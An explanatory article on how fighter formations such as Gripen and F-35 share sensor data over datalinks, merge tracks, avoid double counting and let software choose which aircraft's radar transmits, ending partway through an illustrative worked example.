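# Automated sensor and datalink functions in fighter formations, and the pilot's trust in them

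## Fighter aircraft that share what their sensors see

Fighter aircraft usually fly in formations of two to four that carry out one mission together; pilots call a group of four a four-ship. In current types such as the Swedish Saab Gripen and the American Lockheed Martin F-35, the aircraft in a formation send each other what their sensors detect over a datalink, a radio connection that carries data automatically and without speech. Software in each aircraft combines the data, rates its quality and directs the sensors. Much of the detail is secret, and much of the public information comes from the manufacturers.

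When four Gripens fly tens of kilometres apart, a screen in the middle of each instrument panel shows a view from above of the pilot's own aircraft, the other three, and the objects that any of the four has detected. The journalist Penney, writing in *Flight International* around 2001, described this tactical display as a fused image of radar and infrared data, to which the datalink adds information from the other aircraft and from a fighter controller on the ground. The F-35 has a similar screen. Skaff (2013), Lockheed Martin's principal engineer for the F-35 cockpit interface, explained that a red diamond marks an enemy, a green circle a friend, and a yellow square a suspect, so pilots don't have to rely on colour alone to identify an object. He said that a newcomer in the fourth aircraft sees the same picture as a leader with 1,000 hours in the type, although the leader will get more from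 it.

Each symbol stands for a track, which is the software's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. The estimate is based on past measurements, all slightly inaccurate, and becomes more out of date until the next measurement arrives. In The Strategist's *More than ever, airpower will depend on sharing data. Watch Sweden* (2025), the Saab operations adviser Jussi Halmetoja says that "every track is wrong, and every coordinate is wrong". Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors or aircraft into one track per object, so if three sensors have detected the same bomber, the pilot should see one bomber. Some of the data are onboard data, from the aircraft's own sensors, and the rest are off-board data, from other sources.

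Sensors can be active or passive. An active sensor transmits a signal and measures the echo, as a radar normally does. This gives a good measurement of distance, but an enemy with a suitable receiver can detect the transmission and learn that a fighter is there. A passive sensor only receives, picking up heat from an engine or radio waves from someone else's radar. This does not reveal the aircraft, but one passive sensor generally gives a direction without a distance. Air forces therefore have rules on when an aircraft may transmit, known as emission control. Much of the value of a datalink is that it makes these rules less restrictive in practice, because four aircraft that share data need fewer transmissions in total than four that do not.

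### What the pilot used to do by hand

In an older fighter the pilot operated the radar manually, choosing how wide the antenna swept from side to side and how far up or down it pointed (the tilt). Tilt was easy to get wrong. At a distance of 60 kilometres, an error of one degree moves the centre of the beam by about a kilometre, enough to pass over or under an aircraft whose height the pilot has misjudged. The pilot also set the gain, the amplification of the returning signal. Weak echoes vanished if the gain was too low, and noise filled the screen if it was too high. The refresh rate followed largely from the other choices, because an antenna turning at a given speed takes about twice as long to cover a sector twice as wide.

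Skaff recounts what a weapon systems officer in the two-seat F-15E Strike Eagle told him about the job. The officer scanned separate displays for radar, electronic warfare and the datalink, adjusted the controls, formed a mental picture of the battle and described it to the pilot. The four officers in a formation then told each other by radio what their screens showed and tried to agree on one account. Skaff says that experienced crews did this extremely well, and that reaching that level took hundreds of hours.

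Putting everything on one screen did not solve the problem by itself. As a new F-16 pilot, Skaff flew practice fights against fighters that had just received JTIDS, an early terminal for the NATO datalink Link 16. Their display laid every track, friend or foe, over the radar picture. The opponents stared at it and lost sight of the fight outside the canopy, and the joke afterwards was that "they died with more SA than anyone" (SA is situation awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft). Skaff was on the winning side and later worked professionally on the competing solution, so his story proves little about datalinks in general. But it does explain why designers of later cockpits wanted software to merge the tracks before the pilot saw them and to take over the sensor settings.

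### From the Draken to the F-35

The first Swedish fighter datalink connected aircraft with the ground rather than with each other. Larsson (2005), in *Svenska flygvapnets styrdatasystem*, a history of the Swedish Air Force's control-data system, dates the planning to the mid-1950s and the building to the early 1960s. Sweden wanted the link because Soviet bombers flew fast and high and voice radio might be jammed. Speed mattered as much as resistance to jamming, and Larsson reproduces a rough estimate that the time from detecting a bomber to giving the fighter an order was two to five minutes when people relayed reports by voice, and six to ten seconds with the computerised control system of the 1960s.

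A 2019 article by the Czech writer Aleš Hottmar, available in a forum thread on the Gripen's electronics, describes how the link worked. The link entered service on the B and D versions of the Saab J 35 Draken in 1963 and on the F version in 1965, and it carried data one way only. Each message had 103 bits, 68 of them flight information: the target's height, course, direction and distance, plus one of 20 fixed commands such as "new target" or "land". At 3,000 bits per second, a transmitter could send about 30 messages a second, so 30 fighters in one area could each receive a new one every second. The pilot followed the instruments to the target without speaking or switching on the radar. According to The Strategist, the Swedes disguised the cockpit indicator as a backup instrument, and even a friendly guest pilot would not have known what it was.

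The fighter version of the next aircraft, the JA 37 Viggen, did some of the calculations that had previously been done on the ground. *JA 37* (Gribbe, 2008) is the edited transcript of a seminar at which engineers and pilots recalled the work. Bengt Sjöberg of Saab said that computers on the ground had calculated steering orders and sent them to the Draken, whereas the Viggen received the target's position, calculated its own approach and showed the situation on a map display. He remembered the air force's test pilots rejecting that display in writing and asking for a bigger mechanical course indicator. They got a small one, mounted above the screen, and fighter pilots later told him that they had hardly looked at the indicator. Hasse Olofsson, who had worked on cockpit displays for the procurement authority, recalled no such resistance, only pilots with firm demands. The test pilot Ulf Frieberg's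 account was closer to Sjöberg's. He said that a group of very skilled Draken pilots had needed persuading, and that a better map had persuaded them.

The Viggen also received a link between fighters, and the evidence for a working four-ship link is good for the 1990s but thin for 1979. The Strategist says the aircraft replaced the Draken in 1979 with a four-ship link that nobody matched until the American F-22 entered service in 2005. Hottmar dates the first delivery to a squadron to June 1980, and the link between fighters probably came some years after that. It was in use by 1990, when *JA 37 Jaktviggen*, in the Swedish Air Force's magazine FV-Nytt, reported that the radar could now follow several targets at once and that this, together with the fighter link, opened up new tactics. *En bättre omvärld* (Nilsson, 1999) adds that since 1997 pilots in the Viggen simulator had been able to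 train against about twenty targets with several members of their own group shown on the simulated link.

The claim that nobody else had anything comparable is even weaker. Heatblur's *Link 4A & C Data Link*, a section of a flight simulator manual, describes a link that let up to four American F-14 Tomcats share target tracks. A simulator manual is not a strong source, but the F-14 left American service in 2006, a year after the F-22 arrived, so its link almost certainly came before the F-22's. The Soviet MiG-31 interceptor also had a datalink, by most accounts before the Viggen had its fighter link.

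The Swedish links may have stood out mainly for how much information they carried. The Gripen entered Swedish service in 1996 with a link that connected up to four aircraft over as much as 500 kilometres and showed each pilot the others' position, speed, fuel and weapons. The journalist Bill Sweetman described it in an article written before the F-22 entered service, which is quoted in overscan (PaulMM)'s thread. The radars could also exchange plots, the single echoes from which a track is built. A radar that searches while it tracks usually needs three plots to establish a track, and with the link those three could come from different aircraft, even if none had enough alone. Sweetman drew partly on a paper by Ericsson, the radar's manufacturer, so his account is partly a supplier's description of its own product.

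The Strategist claims that the Gripen shared fuel and weapon data and a common picture 20 years before the F-35 could do anything similar. That is about right for the F-35, which the US Marine Corps declared operational in 2015, but the comparison leaves out the F-22, which had been flying with its own link for ten years by then. The larger change in the American aircraft was that the link and the sensors worked together more closely. Skaff describes the F-35's fusion software as a loop that builds the picture, assigns tasks to the sensors to fill gaps in it, and sends the result to the other aircraft.

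### Three kinds of link

Link 16 is the common datalink of NATO and its partners. *Fighters benefit from Link 16* (Petersante, 2003) reported that the US Air Force had fitted it to more than 600 F-15s. The F-35 also carries Link 16, but uses a second link, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), to exchange data with other F-35s without giving away their position. The table compares both with the Gripen's fighter link as Sweetman and Penney described it.

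| Link | Who can join | What it carries | How easily an enemy can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Aircraft, ships and ground units of many countries, if they have a terminal | Positions and identities of members, tracks, commands, electronic-warfare data, text, images, voice | Relatively easily, since it broadcasts widely |
| MADL | Mainly F-35s | Data from each aircraft's fusion software, which the others use to build their own picture | With difficulty, since it uses narrow beams aimed at the receiving aircraft |
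| Gripen fighter link | Up to four Gripens, with a ground controller also connected | Position, speed, fuel, weapons, targets, orders, radar plots | Unclear; the public claims concern jamming |

Link 16 gains its reach by broadcasting. It has no central station, so losing one member does not bring down the network, according to the trade magazine Armada International. It also hops rapidly between frequencies, which makes it hard to jam. Its transmissions can still be detected, however, and early F-22s could receive Link 16 but not transmit on it because transmitting would have revealed their position. A narrow beam reduces that danger because a listener outside it picks up very little, but each aircraft must know where to aim, and outsiders cannot simply tune in. In 2010 the US Air Force cancelled its plan to put MADL, a narrow-beam link, on the F-22, saying the technology was immature. Its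 two stealth fighters, the F-22 and F-35, therefore did not get a common narrow-beam link.

Sweetman wrote that almost the only way to jam the Gripen's link was to place a jamming aircraft directly between two Gripens. His claim does not cover how far away an enemy could detect the signal. The Strategist calls the Viggen's link far faster than Link 16, which typically runs at between 31.6 and 115.2 kilobits per second, but gives no figure for the Viggen's link.

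### What the software has taken over

Several functions that depend on the link now run with little or no action by the pilot:

- Merging tracks. Skaff describes this for the F-35 and Halmetoja for the Gripen E, the current version, whose 40 antennas per aircraft listen in all directions.
- Locating emitters from several aircraft. Two fighters that receive the same enemy radar from different places can find it where their lines of bearing cross. The Strategist credits the Viggen with this and Sweetman the Gripen.
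- Choosing sensors. In Skaff's example an infrared sensor has a precise direction to an object but no good distance, so the software points the radar along the same line to measure it. In the Gripen E, according to Halmetoja, the choice extends to which aircraft in the formation uses its radar.
- Sharing fuel and weapon status. Penney reported around 2001 that the Gripen sent this automatically to every member of the flight, and quoted a Saab engineer as saying that the link needed "almost no pilot administration".
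- Supporting a missile that another aircraft has fired. A long-range missile needs updates on its target while it flies. Sweetman described one Gripen launching and turning away while a second passed tracking data to the missile, and Halmetoja says the same of the newer Meteor missile.

The pilot still launches the weapon, but software, some of it running in other aircraft, now produces most of the picture used to make that decision. There are three views of how far the pilot should trust this picture. Halmetoja wants a pilot who "trusts the system" and leaves the radar controls alone, because a manual change can spoil the sensor fusion for the whole formation. The second view is that the pilot should remain able to question the picture and correct the software. The third is that the pilot should trust the system only as far as tests have shown it to be reliable.

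## How the aircraft build one picture from many sensors

*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) explains how the F-35's software turns sensor data into tracks on the pilot's screen. All four authors worked for Lockheed Martin, so the paper describes how the software should work, and it gives no figures on how accurate the tracks are.

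### One detection in the F-35

Suppose another aircraft switches on its radar and an F-35's electronic-warfare receivers pick up the signal. Their antennas measure the signal's horizontal direction but not its vertical angle. The receivers also measure features of the radar pulses, which software compares with a file of known radars loaded for the mission. The F-35 now has a bearing and a probable type of radar, but not the distance to the other aircraft.

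The report goes to the fusion engine, the software that merges the reports. The first step, called association, is to work out whether the report concerns an object that already has a track or a new one. Lemons and colleagues do not say how the F-35 does this. The usual method is to predict where each known object should be at the moment of the measurement, then check whether the measurement lies close enough to a prediction, given the likely errors in both.

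Matching measurements to tracks is easy with one bomber over an empty sea but hard when several fighters fly close together. In *Estimation and Prediction for Advanced Situational Awareness*, Lennartsson, Sjanic and Hendeby (2025) simulated a radar tracking three objects whose paths cross, and added false echoes. Their starting method assigns measurements to tracks to minimize the total mismatch. But where two paths cross, a measurement is close to both predictions and can be assigned to the wrong track. Two of the three researchers work at Saab, but they used open-source software, so the simulation doesn't show how well the Gripen performs.

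After association, the software updates its estimate of the object's position and velocity, and for a manoeuvring aircraft it may estimate acceleration too. The new estimate combines the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is likely to have the smaller error. The software also stores a covariance, which is an estimate of how large the track's errors are likely to be. The covariance grows while no data arrive and shrinks with each measurement.

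The software also estimates which side the object belongs to, its class and its exact type, and attaches a confidence to the result. The pilot can set what the sensors must establish, and how confidently, before the software declares an object's identity under the rules of engagement.

The software then writes the updated track to the system track file, which supplies the cockpit display, the weapons and the countermeasures. About once a second it ranks the tracks and checks whether each is accurate and complete enough. If a track falls short, as this one does because it lacks a distance, it sends a request to the sensor manager, the software that controls where each sensor looks.

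Thomas Frey, one of the four authors, gave a larger example at a conference in June 2018, which Aviation Today reported. In his example, 35 aircraft are near an F-35. The infrared sensor detects all of them but measures only their directions. The electronic-warfare receivers detect 22, and six are in the radar's field of view. With data from allies added, the fusion engine should show where all 35 are and which are enemies, and give its confidence as a percentage. At least seven of the aircraft therefore appear only on the infrared sensor, so their distances have to come from another source, such as a bearing measured by a second aircraft.

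Lockheed Martin's later descriptions are more general. *Outsight In* (2024) describes fusion as the automatic merging of data from sensors throughout the jet, and *How the F-35 Connects the Battlespace* (2025) describes a single integrated picture. The F-35 has received further software releases since 2018, so details such as the once-a-second check may have changed, but the order of the steps probably still holds.

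### What merging adds

Merging reduces errors because some of them cancel out. Suppose that two sensors measure an object's position along a line, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one sensor's error gives no clue to the other's. Let σ₁ and σ₂ stand for the typical errors (strictly, the standard deviations; about two thirds of errors are smaller). The best merged estimate is an average in which each measurement has a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error. The typical error σ of that average follows from:

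1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Merging two measurements with errors of 300 metres each gives an error of about 212 metres. If one sensor has an error of 300 metres and the other 100, the merged error is about 95 metres. The less accurate sensor then adds little, but it doesn't make the result worse as long as the software has a good estimate of that sensor's error. These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are mostly secret.

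In two or three dimensions, the covariance is a table of numbers, and the likely error can be drawn as an ellipse around the object. A radar measures distance better than direction, so its ellipse is short along the line of sight and wide across it. An infrared sensor that measures only direction has a long, thin ellipse pointing away from the aircraft. The area where the two overlap is much smaller than either ellipse, which is why the F-35's software points the radar along the infrared sensor's line in Skaff's example.

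Two aircraft can also find a distance without transmitting at the target. As an illustration, take two fighters 20 kilometres apart and a target 60 kilometres away, opposite the midpoint between them. Each fighter measures the bearing with a typical error of half a degree. The two lines cross at a shallow angle, so a small swing of either line moves the crossing point a long way. If R is the distance to the target, b the distance between the fighters and δ the bearing error in radians, the error in distance is roughly:

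√2 × δ × (R²/b) × (1 + b²/4R²)

For this case the formula gives about 2.3 kilometres. The error falls to about 1.2 kilometres if the fighters fly 40 kilometres apart.

| Distance between the fighters | Angle at which the bearings cross | Typical error in distance | Typical error sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 10° | 4.5 km | 0.4 km |
| 20 km | 19° | 2.3 km | 0.4 km |
| 40 km | 37° | 1.2 km | 0.4 km |

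The error also grows roughly with the square of the distance to the target. At 120 kilometres, two fighters 20 kilometres apart would typically misplace it by about 9 kilometres.

The Strategist says that two Viggens, with their radars only receiving, could combine bearings and elevations into a track precise enough for firing weapons, but it gives no accuracy figure. A single pair of bearings like those in the table would be a poor basis for a shot. But fighters take bearings repeatedly, and combining sixteen independent pairs would reduce the 2.3-kilometre error to about 0.6 kilometres. The claim is plausible because a missile with its own seeker only needs to get near the target.

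Several transmitters make the geometry harder. If two fighters each receive signals from the same two radars, the four lines of bearing can cross in four places, but only two of the crossings mark radar positions. The software can discard the false crossings if the radars' signals differ, for example in frequency, or if the bearings from a third aircraft pass well clear of them.

### Counting one report several times

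The merging formula holds only when the errors are independent. Suppose one report with an error of 300 metres reaches an aircraft nine times by different routes, and the software treats the copies as nine independent measurements. The software then divides the error by three, the square root of nine, and reports 100 metres. The true error is still 300 metres, because the copies contain no new measurements.

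Relaying a track between fighters even a few times can make their software count the same measurement repeatedly, a problem engineers call data incest. Suppose fighter A measures a target once and sends the track to fighter B, which has no data of its own. B sends the track back, and A merges it with the track it already has and sends B the result. B merges in the same way, and the exchange continues. After three round trips, A's software has counted the single measurement 13 times and estimates the track's error at 83 metres.

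The false precision can then make the software reject accurate measurements. Suppose a radar with an error of 50 metres measures the target 400 metres from its track. If the track's stated error is a realistic 300 metres, this is unremarkable, because the typical difference between track and measurement would be about 304 metres. If the stated error is 100 metres, the typical difference should be only 112 metres, and software that accepts differences of up to three times that will reject the measurement. It may then keep the bad track and start a second one for the same aircraft. The F-35's once-a-second check would not help if it relied on the covariance, because it would not request a better measurement for a track that appears accurate enough.

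Tracks can share errors even when the aircraft have exchanged no data. If both trackers assume that the target flies roughly straight, both will be wrong in the same direction when it turns. *Track Fusion Design in Decentralized Target Tracking* (Forsling, 2023) lists the shared target and shared information as the main sources of related errors, and concludes that tracks "cannot be trusted" if the software ignores these errors. An earlier related thesis, *Decentralized Estimation Using Conservative Information Extraction*, adds that in the worst case the estimates diverge, so that the track moves further and further from the target.

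### How designers prevent double counting

Each F-35 transmits only what it has measured with its own sensors, which Frey calls Tier 1 data. The pilot sees Tier 3 data, which also include what the aircraft has received from others. Frey calls the received data "rumors". Because the aircraft do not pass these on, one aircraft's measurement cannot come back to it through another. Each F-35 builds its own merged picture from first-hand reports. Frey said that tests had included successful missile shots based on shared target data, although Aviation Today's article does not give the number.

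This rule does not prevent all double counting. Lemons and colleagues write that MADL, the F-35's own datalink, carries each track's state and covariance along with identification features and passive radio data. Successive versions of a track share most of their measurements, even if all of them are first-hand. A receiving aircraft that treated each version as new would count the older measurements again.

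One solution is to send only the information that is new since the previous report. Barker, Mori and colleagues (1998), in *Data Fusion Processing for the Multi-Spectral Sensor Surveillance System (M4S)*, describe how Raytheon did this between the sensors and the fusion software of a planned surveillance aircraft. The software subtracted the information in the previous report from the current estimate of a target, leaving what they call a tracklet. Lemons and colleagues do not say whether the F-35 does anything similar.

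The Tier 1 rule also applies only to F-35s. Tracks that arrive over Link 16 may already contain merged data, which could in principle include the receiving F-35's own report. Link 16 limits this with a rule that normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it.

Another safeguard is to attach a record of origin to the data, so that the software can identify its own report when it returns. This is practical in a small formation with a good link. But the record grows each time data are merged, and messages may get lost or have no room for it. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues write in *Decentralized Data Fusion* that keeping track of common information is in general "cumbersome, or even impossible".

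If the software cannot tell what two tracks have in common, it can merge them by a cautious rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) calls covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced, the most popular of these. For a single dimension it reads:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

The software chooses ω between 0 and 1, usually to minimise the error of the combined track. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to one, the rule averages the information in the tracks instead of adding it. Combining nine copies of a report with a 300-metre error therefore still gives an error of 300 metres. But combining two independent estimates with 300-metre errors also gives 300 metres, when the error should be 212 metres.

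Covariance intersection loses less accuracy when the tracks are accurate in different directions. If one track has an error of 100 metres in distance and 1,000 metres sideways, and the other has the reverse, the combined error is about 141 metres in each direction, compared with just under 100 metres using the ordinary formula. In exchange, the stated error is never too small, provided that the original tracks did not understate theirs.

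Forsling compared four merging rules in simulations with three trackers and one target. The ordinary formula gave the smallest stated errors, but clearly understated the real ones. Covariance intersection and a variant of it did not understate the real errors. The fourth rule, the largest ellipsoid method, gave smaller stated errors than those two, but understated the real errors slightly. Forsling measured tracking performance by the covariance, which is the stated error, because a user in the air does not know the true error. The ordinary formula therefore scored well partly because it understates errors, which also makes it risky. Forsling concludes that designers have to compromise between performance and a credible statement of uncertainty.

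Covariance intersection is in use on drones. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes drones that each track obstacles at sea, share only the position part of their tracks and use this method to merge them. For air combat, Lennartsson and colleagues still call the double use of data an "inherently difficult problem" and plan to draw on covariance intersection. These researchers, who have links to the Gripen's manufacturer, regard the general problem as open, but their research plan does not show that the Gripen lacks a solution.

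### Misaligned sensors and duplicate tracks

Averaging does not remove an error that all of a sensor's measurements share. If an antenna points half a degree away from its supposed direction, everything it detects at 60 kilometres appears about 520 metres to one side. The covariance will not include this error unless the designers have allowed for it. Topland's doctoral thesis, *Joint Multisensor Fusion and Tracking Using Distributed Radars* (2016), is about fusion with such systematic errors.

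Each aircraft also needs an accurate measure of its own position and heading. If a fighter is 500 metres from where its navigation system places it, every object it reports will be 500 metres out too. A heading error rotates all the reported positions around the aircraft. Satellite navigation normally keeps the position error small, but an enemy can jam it. The aircraft then relies on its inertial system, which calculates position from measured accelerations and rotations and slowly drifts. The unsolved problems that Lennartsson and colleagues list include how an aircraft with an uncertain position can use its neighbours' data and how it can send them useful data.

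The aircraft need accurate clocks because their targets move fast. If a target is flying at 300 metres a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second puts its calculated position off by 30 metres. Lemons and colleagues report that the F-35 gets its position, attitude and time from an inertial system and a jam-resistant GPS receiver.

Errors of this kind can turn one aircraft into two symbols. Suppose that fighter A places a bomber 500 metres too far west and fighter B places it 500 metres too far east. The software receives two positions a kilometre apart, each with a stated error of perhaps 100 metres, and would naturally treat them as two bombers. A wider tolerance would prevent this, but the software might then merge two fighters that really are a kilometre apart into one track. For a pilot counting enemy aircraft, a missing one is probably worse than an extra one.

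Duplicate tracks have other causes. A sensor may lose an object and find it again under a new track number. Neighbouring infrared cameras on the F-35 have overlapping fields of view, so two of them can detect the same aircraft. When the F-35 cannot determine whether an object is in the air or on the surface, it sends the data to both an air model and a surface model, and each may create a track.

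One ship or aircraft can also carry several radars. Barker and colleagues describe a laboratory demonstration in which a simulated surveillance aircraft received signals from ten radars, and software traced them to five ships. The software combined tracks partly by using tables of which features can occur together on one vessel. Fusion reduced the display from 27 tracks with large errors to five tracks. The developers ran the demonstration themselves, with simulated sensors and slow-moving ships, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence about fighters.

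Lemons and colleagues describe the amount and detail of the data from the F-35's MADL datalink as one of the largest challenges in the fusion design, because the software had to ensure that the displayed tracks were real and not duplicates. Developers addressed the resulting display clutter in the last few software versions of the development phase.

The format of data from other types of aircraft can also cause confusion. Greg Lemons told Aviation Today that the Link 16 standard leaves "a lot of leeway", so information the sender considers good may only confuse the receiver's software. His team flew with a receiving terminal to find out what other aircraft would get from the F-35.

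### Raw measurements or finished tracks

Many of these problems arise because aircraft exchange finished tracks. In principle they could exchange raw measurements, whose errors are easier to treat as independent. Raw data also include details that are lost in later processing, such as the weak echoes that a sensor normally discards. Two echoes that are each too weak to count may together be enough to indicate a target. Newman and Mitzel, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, report that fusing raw or nearly raw data significantly improved detection, tracking and classification. Their cases are from ground, sea and space operations, so they do not show how large the gain would be for four fighters.

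Bath explains that the processor in the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability receives unfiltered measurements of distance, bearing and elevation, and builds an identical picture on each platform. The system shares the data over its own high-capacity, jam-resistant link. A fighter has less room for equipment than a ship and stronger reasons to limit its transmissions.

The first Gripens could share single radar echoes as well as tracks, which was easier because the aircraft were alike. An Ericsson paper, quoted in the article that overscan (PaulMM) reposted, compares two radars of the same type, each with precise knowledge of where both aircraft are, to human twins who can communicate "without explaining everything". Sensors of different types have to exchange more information and need more adjustment. Mitchell and Schuck (2024), who both work for Lockheed Martin, write in *An Open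 Architecture for Data Fusion* that engineers have to tune every practical fusion engine to its application before it works acceptably with real data.

Finished tracks take up less of the link's capacity than measurements do, and often they are all that is available. The software must then match the tracks with each other before merging them, without access to the underlying measurements, as Thomas and Turpen (2013) note in *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms*. Sharma (2023) calls merging at this level sub-optimal and adds that the errors the tracks share are often unknown. Barker and colleagues chose it over central processing of all the data, even though they cited research that favoured the central method in a number of circumstances. Separate trackers for each sensor spread the computing load and made it easier to add a new sensor. A system can also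 combine measurements and tracks. Saab's *Track Data Fusion Engine*, a surveillance product and not the Gripen's own software, merges measurements from several sensors with tracks from other systems.

Saab's adviser Jussi Halmetoja said in a video about the Gripen E that "we do the fusion at the lowest level, on the platform", to get the greatest possible fidelity. The Strategist quotes him and adds, from an earlier paper, that this also reduces datalink traffic. Both reasons make sense if each aircraft merges its own sensors' raw data on board and sends out only the much smaller result. But Halmetoja also says that the four aircraft share data at a high rate, and he does not specify how much of it is raw. His account is therefore not enough to determine how the Gripen avoids double counting.

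### Why every track is wrong

Halmetoja's remark that every track and coordinate is wrong is literally true, and the error can be large when a target manoeuvres. If a fighter flying at 300 metres a second starts a 5 g turn, five seconds later it is about 600 metres from where straight flight would have taken it. Lennartsson and colleagues note that a highly manoeuvrable jet can make the tracking software lose it altogether. They suggest running several models of motion side by side, such as one for straight flight and one for turns.

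A coordinate that is wrong by 600 metres can still be good enough for a pilot deciding whether to turn north, but the same error matters a great deal in the last seconds of a missile's flight. Halmetoja would handle the remaining errors by updating a missile such as the Meteor by datalink until its own radar seeker takes over near the target.

The pilot therefore needs to know how wrong a track is likely to be. In Deep Product Interviews' *Gripen E*, Halmetoja said that the pilot always has an indication of how good the data are, but he would not explain how the aircraft presents it. His claims call for caution because he does "a lot of marketing and sales support" for the Gripen, as he said in the shorter version of the interview, *F-35 versus Gripen E* (Tuma, 2025). He also said that Saab uses machine learning more to support the pilot's decisions than on the physical sensor data, where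 designers always want to know what will happen. Predictable software is easier to test, but it can still repeat a mistake. If the quality indication depends on a covariance that double counting has made too small, the pilot will see a good rating for a track that is 300 metres off.

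## How the software chooses which aircraft's radar transmits

When a track's stated error is too large, a sensor has to measure the target again. Choosing that sensor was once the pilot's job. In *Sensor Management for Fighter Applications*, Musick and Malhotra (2006) summarized eleven years of work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on giving the job to software. They wrote that the need for data depends on so many uncertain and changing factors that planning the measurements had gone "beyond the ability of the pilot". When their project began in 1993, most sensing schedules in service were largely fixed.

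### The F-35's control loop

Lockheed Martin has published an outline of how the F-35 does this. The software checks the tracks once a second and sends the sensor manager a request for each shortfall it finds. Lemons and colleagues explain that requests about aircraft and requests about ships or ground targets come from separate parts of the fusion software but compete for the same sensors. The sensor manager ranks the requests by priority and selects a sensor mode that should supply the missing information. The new measurement updates the track, and the next check shows whether a shortfall remains.

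SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012), an article that relies heavily on Skaff, reports that the fusion software commands the radar most of the time with little or no pilot involvement. The software also passes tracks between sensors. If a target leaves the radar's field of view, the infrared cameras keep updating the track until the radar or another sensor can detect the target again.

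The sensor manager must also leave time to search for aircraft that have no track yet. The F-35's radar performs its tasks one at a time, but it switches between them so quickly that the pilot seems to see air and ground at once. Suppose that updating one track takes 20 milliseconds and that each track needs an update every second. Thirty tracks then use 0.6 seconds of every second, which leaves 0.4 for searching. If a complete search takes four seconds of radar time, the radar finishes one every ten seconds. With 40 tracks it finishes one every 20 seconds, during which an untracked aircraft flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres. With 50 tracks, the updates leave no time for searching.

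Lemons and colleagues write that the F-35 balances the two needs, but they don't give the proportions. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) describes a method that minimises a weighted sum of all track errors and the expected number of undetected targets. In *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), engineers at Leonardo in Edinburgh trained neural networks to direct a simulated radar. Most of their methods searched about equally well, but searching and tracking at the same time was harder. Leonardo also makes the Gripen E's radar, but this research does not show that any Gripen uses such a network.

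### One aircraft's sensors or the whole formation's

The loop that Lemons and colleagues describe makes decisions for "the onboard sensor resource", meaning the sensors of the F-35 that runs the software. Data from other aircraft still affect those decisions, because a good measurement from a wingman removes the shortfall and therefore the reason to transmit. This partly coordinates the formation without any aircraft directing another, but it can fail if one aircraft checks for a shortfall before another's measurement arrives. Suppose fighter A finds a shortfall 0.2 seconds before fighter B runs its own check, and A's new measurement takes 0.3 seconds to reach B. B's software finds the same shortfall, and both radars transmit.

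Two F-35s may also rank the same target differently. Frey told Aviation Today that the software gives a nearby target high priority because the pilot will soon have to make decisions about it, while an aircraft further away may give the same target less attention. In the same article, Greg Lemons described an exchange of data that each aircraft fuses for its own pilot, although he also called MADL a way "to extend one avionics system into multiple aircraft", which sounds like common control of the sensors. The F-35's electronic-warfare system can also locate an emitter using several aircraft, which probably needs some coordination between their receivers. None of these descriptions includes software in one F-35 switching on another's radar.

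Saab's public claim for the Gripen E goes further. The Strategist quotes Halmetoja as saying that the system monitors track quality and can use the active radar if the quality "gets really bad". The article adds, without quoting him, that algorithms decide which aircraft's radar in the group to use. This appears to be a paraphrase of Halmetoja, who gave it more general support in an interview with Deep Product Interviews. He said that all the sensors in a formation work together automatically to acquire and maintain tracks, and that the system does whatever it can to improve the picture when its quality falls. He also said that a pilot can send a sensor task to another Gripen, though in that case the pilot chooses which aircraft should help.

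Neither company has published the rule that selects a sensor, how that rule rates exposure, or the track quality at which a radar starts to transmit. Saab has not said whether one Gripen chooses for all four or each calculates the choice separately. The public evidence therefore shows what Saab claims about the function, but not how well it works.

### Enough accuracy for the least exposure

Any software that makes this choice has to solve some version of the same problem: bring every track to the required quality at the least cost in exposure and radar time. In mathematical form, the software selects a set of measurements that

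minimises the sum of (eᵢ + c × tᵢ), while keeping σⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every track j

eᵢ is the exposure from measurement i, tᵢ is the radar time it takes, and c converts time into the same units as exposure. σⱼ is the expected error of track j after the measurements, and rⱼ is the largest error allowed. Each radar must also keep its reserve of time for searching.

The software can estimate σⱼ before any radar transmits, because the merging formula uses only the typical errors of the track and the sensor, not the reading. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses a similar measure, the sum of the squared typical errors in a target's two horizontal coordinates. The error depends on how long the radar dwells on the target and how soon it returns. A longer dwell gives a better measurement but leaves less time for other tracks.

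Musick and Malhotra criticised methods that rely on position error alone because they cannot compare a mode that measures speed with one that identifies the type of aircraft. Their project developed a measure called discrimination gain, which estimates how much a measurement would narrow the range of possible states of the target. In principle, this puts detection, tracking and identification on one scale. They also warned against collections of hand-written rules, the usual approach before the 1990s. Such rules can fail when a situation differs slightly from the one their designers had in mind, and without an underlying theory, their results cannot be compared with the best possible result.

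With four radars and ten tracks, and at most one radar per track, there are nearly ten million ways to assign the radars. Planning two rounds ahead raises the number to about 95 trillion, so many methods consider only the immediate benefit. This can be a mistake when, for example, a target is about to fly behind a mountain, because measuring it now may be worth the exposure even though its track is still good enough. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* extends an earlier single-step method to plan further ahead with several sensors, and reports benefits in simulation.

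### A worked example

Suppose four fighters share a target track with a typical error of 1,000 metres, which must fall below 300 metres. Three of their radars can detect the target, and each may take one measurement. Exposure scores run from 0 (no danger) to 1 (unacceptable). All the numbers are invented.

| Radar | Error of its measurement | Error after merging | Exposure cost | Below 300 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
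| Aircraft 1 | 200 m | 196 m | 0.9 | Yes |
| Aircraft 2 | 250 m | 243 m | 0.3 | Yes |
| Aircraft 3 | 400 m | 371 m | 0.1 | No |
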